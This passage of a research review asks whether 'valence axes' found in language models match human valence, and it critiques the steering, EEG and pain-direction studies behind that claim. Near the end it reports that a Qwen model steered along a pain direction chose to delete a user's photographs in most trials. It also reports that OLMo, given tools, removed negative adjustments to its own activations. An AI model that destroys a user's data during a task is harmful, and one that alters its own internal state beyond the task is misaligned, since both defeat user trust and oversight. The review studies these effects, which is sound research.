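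Brain damage could provide a second test. If a patient who had lost the shared code could still enjoy a sweet drink and a beautiful picture, and had trouble only choosing between them, that would be strong evidence for two kinds. If she enjoyed neither, although her senses worked normally, the shared code would seem to be part of what makes experiences pleasant.

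## What a valence axis in a language model could match

In 2026 several research groups reported a "valence axis" inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude. Some of the groups compared it with valence in people. Whether the two match depends on what form valence takes in people, so the findings about brains, feelings and choices are directly relevant.

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find a valence axis, researchers typically give the model stories about joy, terror and other emotions and average the activations for each emotion. From each of these averages they subtract the average over all the emotions, which removes what the stories have in common. Then they either find the line along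 which the emotions differ most, known as the first principal component, or fit a direction to ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

Suppose a model used only two numbers instead of thousands.

| Emotion | Average activations | After subtracting the overall average | Position on the main line | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (13, 6) | (3, 1) | +3 | +3 |
| Contentment | (13, 4) | (3, −1) | +3 | +2 |
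| Gloom | (7, 4) | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2 |
| Terror | (7, 6) | (−3, 1) | −3 | −3 |

The emotions differ most in the first number, so the main line runs along it and accounts for 90% of the variance. Positions on the line correlate with the human ratings at 0.98. But the emotions occupy only two positions on it, one for good emotions and one for bad ones, so the line doesn't distinguish joy from contentment.

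Subtracting the average can also create an axis that was not there. Suppose pleasant stories raise one number and unpleasant stories raise another, giving averages of (6, 0) and (0, 6). Measured from neutral text at (0, 0), these averages are at right angles, as separate codes for good and bad would be. But the average of the two is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (3, −3) and (−3, 3), which are opposites.

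### The axis in Claude and other models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. The first principal component of the resulting vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

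The axis does not seem to depend on a model's size or on whether it was trained to follow instructions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026) applied the same method to six of Google's Gemma 2 models, in three sizes, each with and without that training. The first component's correlation with valence was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six, although its share of the variance fell from about 32% in the smallest models to 27% in the largest.

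Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions. In one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the first component alone correlated at 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words. A direction fitted to several components correlated at 0.97 with both the model's ratings and people's, but 27 emotions are few to fit. In a better test, on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the valence axis correlated with valence at 0.71, while the arousal axis correlated with arousal at only 0.23. The researchers recovered similar axes from the emotion data in two Qwen models.

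A model may have several valence axes. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), correlations with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, but the direction changed from layer to layer and depended on which model had written the stories. With one set of stories, Gemma's correlation peaked in layer 13 and was near zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed.

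The arrangement is also slightly curved. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell pairs of emotions apart in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and treated each classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. On the resulting maps, the emotions form a V, with neutral near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Straight lines approximate the curve well, but if good and bad were exact opposites, the arms would form one straight line. One would expect a V from a model that represents both valence and salience, since salience rises along both arms.

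Much of this structure is already present in how people use words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested older word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging these vectors was enough to distinguish stories about twelve emotions, even though the stories avoided naming them. A story about a given emotion scored higher on that emotion than a story about a different one 84–88% of the time (chance is 50%). Hollowell found that Gemma's own table of word vectors, before any layer has processed them, correlates with valence at about 0.5. The layers therefore add something, but a good part of the fit to human ratings can be achieved without understanding the story.

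### Comparisons with brain recordings and images

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the axis with brain activity. The researchers built the axis from nine short stories, one per emotional category, and 50 paraphrases of each. Across 14 language models, it was nearly identical in different sizes of Qwen3 but less consistent between model families, and three older small models had no detectable axis. The researchers then used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, from 123 people who had watched 28 emotional videos. The recordings predicted each video's position on one Qwen model's axis with a correlation of 0.80, and its position on an axis from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, with a correlation of 0.87.

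The researchers conclude that the same valence direction exists in language models and in human brains, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their regression could combine 160 features of the EEG in any proportions, so it could have subtracted a signal for bad from a separate signal for good. It could also have relied on visual differences between amusing and frightening videos. They also examined 36 programs trained to recognise emotions from EEG. The more accurate programs tended to have internal features closer to the language model's axis (a correlation of 0.885), but about 6.5% of randomly chosen directions produced a correlation at least as high.

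A second analysis of EEG from the same collection counts against a close match. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) fed the recordings into a model trained on EEG and looked for the main axis of variation among the nine emotions, as one would in a language model. Joy and fear fell at the same end, so the axis seems to follow arousal. Radwan had to use labels saying which videos were pleasant to fit a valence axis. Valence was not the main way emotions differed in these recordings, although it is in the language models.

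Radwan also built an axis from images in an image model, and it correlated with people's ratings of 11,811 other pictures at 0.64. The method therefore works on images as well as text, although the image axis was built separately from the text axis and in a different model.

### From a fitted axis to human valence

The inference from these results to human valence runs as follows:

1. The axis fits people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are.
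2. Those ratings reflect a single quantity in the human brain.
3. So the axis matches human valence.

The findings about people barely affect the claim that the axis fits the ratings. But they suggest the ratings are less exact than they look, since people can read the same point on a scale as "neutral" or as "moderately happy".

The claim that ratings reflect a single quantity is much weaker. Anyone asked to rate an experience on one scale will give one number, however her brain represents valence. In the odour study, activity in the OFC predicted ratings from −10 to +10, yet the OFC failed the cross-pole test for a single axis. The mouse amygdala has separate cells for good and bad. Čeko and colleagues found that the unpleasantness of pain, sounds and images has specific codes as well as a common one. In Larsen and colleagues' study, graduates felt both happy and sad, which a single valence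 rating would have hidden.

Other findings make it unclear which quantity the ratings reflect. People can rate the word "grief" without grieving, so the ratings may reflect knowledge about emotions, which Ma and Kragel studied, more than feeling. The rats that sought out a shock show that an animal's desire for something need not depend on how pleasant it is. Slimani and colleagues' volunteers put a different price on the same pain when the range of offers changed, whereas a published rating of "pain" stays the same. An axis fitted to such ratings cannot by itself match a quantity that changes with the situation.

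Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because two things can fit the same ratings without matching each other closely. If the axis and a brain signal each correlated with the ratings at 0.81, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.81² − (1 − 0.81²), or about 0.31. At most, the axis's fit to the ratings supports the claim that language models have learned how people rate emotions.

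### Testing a model for a shared, two-ended code

It would be better to test a model for each of the five claims separately. For the supramodality claim, researchers would find the axis using only text in a model that also accepts images, then apply it unchanged to images. Radwan comes closest, with a simple classifier that learned a boundary between good and bad from text and then worked on images. But Radwan had already fitted a separate axis to each kind of material, so the classifier only shows that the two scales line up.

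To test the bipolarity claim, researchers could train a decoder on pleasant items and test it on unpleasant ones, as Sagar and colleagues did with smells. None of these studies reports such a test, although Sun and colleagues' list of rated words would make it easy. Sentences that differ only in a number would be even better, because they hold the wording nearly constant. Sofroniew and colleagues used such sentences to show that activity along a "terrified" direction rises with the dose of a painkiller someone reports taking. Researchers could do the same with winning and losing $10, $100 or $1,000, though they would have to check that the decoder wasn't just tracking the size of the number.

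Some evidence suggests that models handle good and bad news in different layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, studied three small models using sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", a version with "rejected from", and a neutral sentence about an email. Venkatesh replaced the neutral sentence's activations at one layer with those from the good or bad version, and measured how far the model's next-word predictions shifted towards words such as "congratulations". The effect peaked 53–66% of the way through the layers for good news and 14–27% of the way through for bad news.

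The result is less clear than it seems, partly because the "negative" words in Venkatesh's measure were mostly flat ones, such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", so it partly measures warmth. The paper also defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change, but bad news lowers the score. Taken literally, the peak for bad news would be the layer where the score fell least, perhaps an early one where the news had not yet had any effect. Venkatesh also offers a simpler explanation, that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough for early layers to detect. Even if a model detects good and bad news at different depths, it could still combine them on one axis later.

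### Pain in language models

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, asked whether 25 models represent pain separately from other bad things. They averaged the activations for sentences about painful situations, from a cut finger to a humiliation, and subtracted the average for control sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a direction for fear and 0.21 with one for negative emotion, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

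But the controls included fear and negative emotion, so subtracting them removed much of what pain has in common with both. When the researchers subtracted only neutral sentences from every direction, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The models' representation of pain therefore seems to share a lot with those of other bad things and to have a smaller part specific to pain, which resembles what Čeko and colleagues found in people. But Barenholtz found the same pattern in fixed word vectors, so it may only reflect how people write about pain.

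The pain direction also has no clear opposite. Pushing the models away from pain made them write both calm and worried statements, whereas the opposite end of a valence axis should be pleasant. The method may explain this too, because subtracting sentences about fear puts fear on the side opposite pain.

One result suggests that the pain direction represents more than general badness. It responded when a user insulted or manipulated the model, but not when the user described their own suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion responded more to the user's suffering. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found the same pattern in some early and middle layers of three models, but not in the late layers.

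### Testing a model for a currency

Researchers would test the common-currency claim by checking whether very different options have the same value on the axis whenever a model chooses them equally often.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the widest range of options, asking Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from formatting tables to defrauding elderly people. They gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. The model's activation along a "blissful" direction correlated with these scores at 0.71. Adding that direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that is enough for an option chosen half the time to be chosen about 77% of the time. Adding a "hostile" direction lowered scores by 303 points. But Elo scores place any set of choices on a single scale, as a utility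 function does, so they can't show that the model has such a scale inside it. The researchers also used separate directions for 35 emotions, not the valence axis.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, but warned that choosing 3 would bring pain, or promised that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They could decode the kind and intensity of the threatened or promised feeling from the model's activations. Adding a direction from pain to pleasure to those activations changed how the model chose between 2 and 3.

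Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether an axis drives trade-offs. However, the model almost never chose 3 when that choice brought pain, which looks more like a rule against pain than a trade-off. Also, the pleasure prompts attached the feeling to 2 and the pain prompts attached it to 3, so the direction could partly encode which number the prompt singled out. Swapping the numbers would test this.

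### Testing a model for a single process

The single-process claim requires that one direction govern how good a model rates something, whether the model seeks it and how the model learns from it. There is some evidence about learning. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, describe work by Han and colleagues in which directions taken from rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task lined up with the directions for positive and negative emotions.

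Berg and Kaiser's evidence is mixed. They gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to control an "adjustment" to its activations, without explaining that this was a push along a valence direction. The model often removed negative pushes, especially strong ones, but it did not tend to give itself positive ones. If a single quantity determined the model's choices, it should choose a move from 0 to +1 about as readily as a move from −1 to 0. The model may have removed negative pushes partly because they disrupted its work, although it removed random pushes significantly less often.

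### What changing the axis adds

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the axis does more than fit ratings, because altering it changes what models do. Radwan deleted the axis from three models while they judged whether sentences were positive or negative. This lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than one point. Barenholtz says that the comparison with fixed word vectors cannot address such results, and that these results are the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

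Berg and Kaiser's main experiment is the most careful. A model first wrote about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without any interference. The researchers then had it reread the text while they added a positive or negative push only to the passages about one zone. They switched the push off and asked the model to choose a zone. The more positive the push had been, the more likely the model was to choose that zone, even though the text was the same. The effect was robust in five of seven models. In OLMo, it emerged mainly when developers trained the model on which of two answers people prefer.

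These experiments show that models use the information on the axis, which correlations with ratings couldn't show, but not that the axis is a single code. Suppose a model keeps separate scores for good and bad and chooses by subtracting the bad score from the good one. A push of (1, −1) raises the good score by 1 and lowers the bad one by 1, so the difference rises by 2, and the reverse push lowers it by 2. The model would behave as if it had one axis. To distinguish these cases, researchers could push only along the direction from neutral to pleasant and see whether the model's response to unpleasant material weakens.

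The axis may also work in ways that have no counterpart in human valence. Sun and colleagues made models refuse more or fewer requests by pushing them along the arousal axis. They suggest this works partly by changing the probability of words such as "sorry" and "sure", which tend to begin refusals and agreements. That cannot explain the choice between zones, because the zones' names are meaningless. But Berg and Kaiser found about the same effect when the passages described another person's visit, and when the model predicted what a stranger would choose. The model seems to have recorded whether the zone was good or bad, rather than whether it had enjoyed or disliked being there.

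### Matching human valence and feeling anything

No test of a model's activations can settle the shared-feeling claim for that model, because the claim is about what experiences are like. A model could have the same valence code as a human brain without feeling anything, and it could also have feelings that rely on a different code. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings do not imply that Claude has any subjective experience. The directions they identified track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including a user's or a fictional character's, and they found no lasting signal for Claude's own emotional state.

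Researchers can still ask whether a model has states that function like good or bad states. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) calls this "functional welfare" and distinguishes it from conscious wellbeing. It proposes three checks: whether several measures of the state agree, whether the state predicts behaviour outside the situation that produced it, and whether a model trained to have a different state still differs from the original after both have had the same conversation.

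Different measures of the pain direction's effects disagree. When Ferrara added the direction to Qwen2.5-32B during neutral tasks and asked the model what had changed, it did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier could tell the pain state from sadness almost perfectly, and the pain state strongly affected behaviour. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and 16–29% under the sadness direction. Tagliabue and colleagues, who found similar behaviour, think the direction disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it prompts attempts to escape, which would mean it does not work much like pain in an animal.

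The model's silence does not show that it felt nothing, since its training may have taught it to deny having feelings. A report of pain would not show that it felt pain, either. Ferrara trained smaller models to name the added state, and they did so correctly on every new task, but any program can learn to report a number it has access to.
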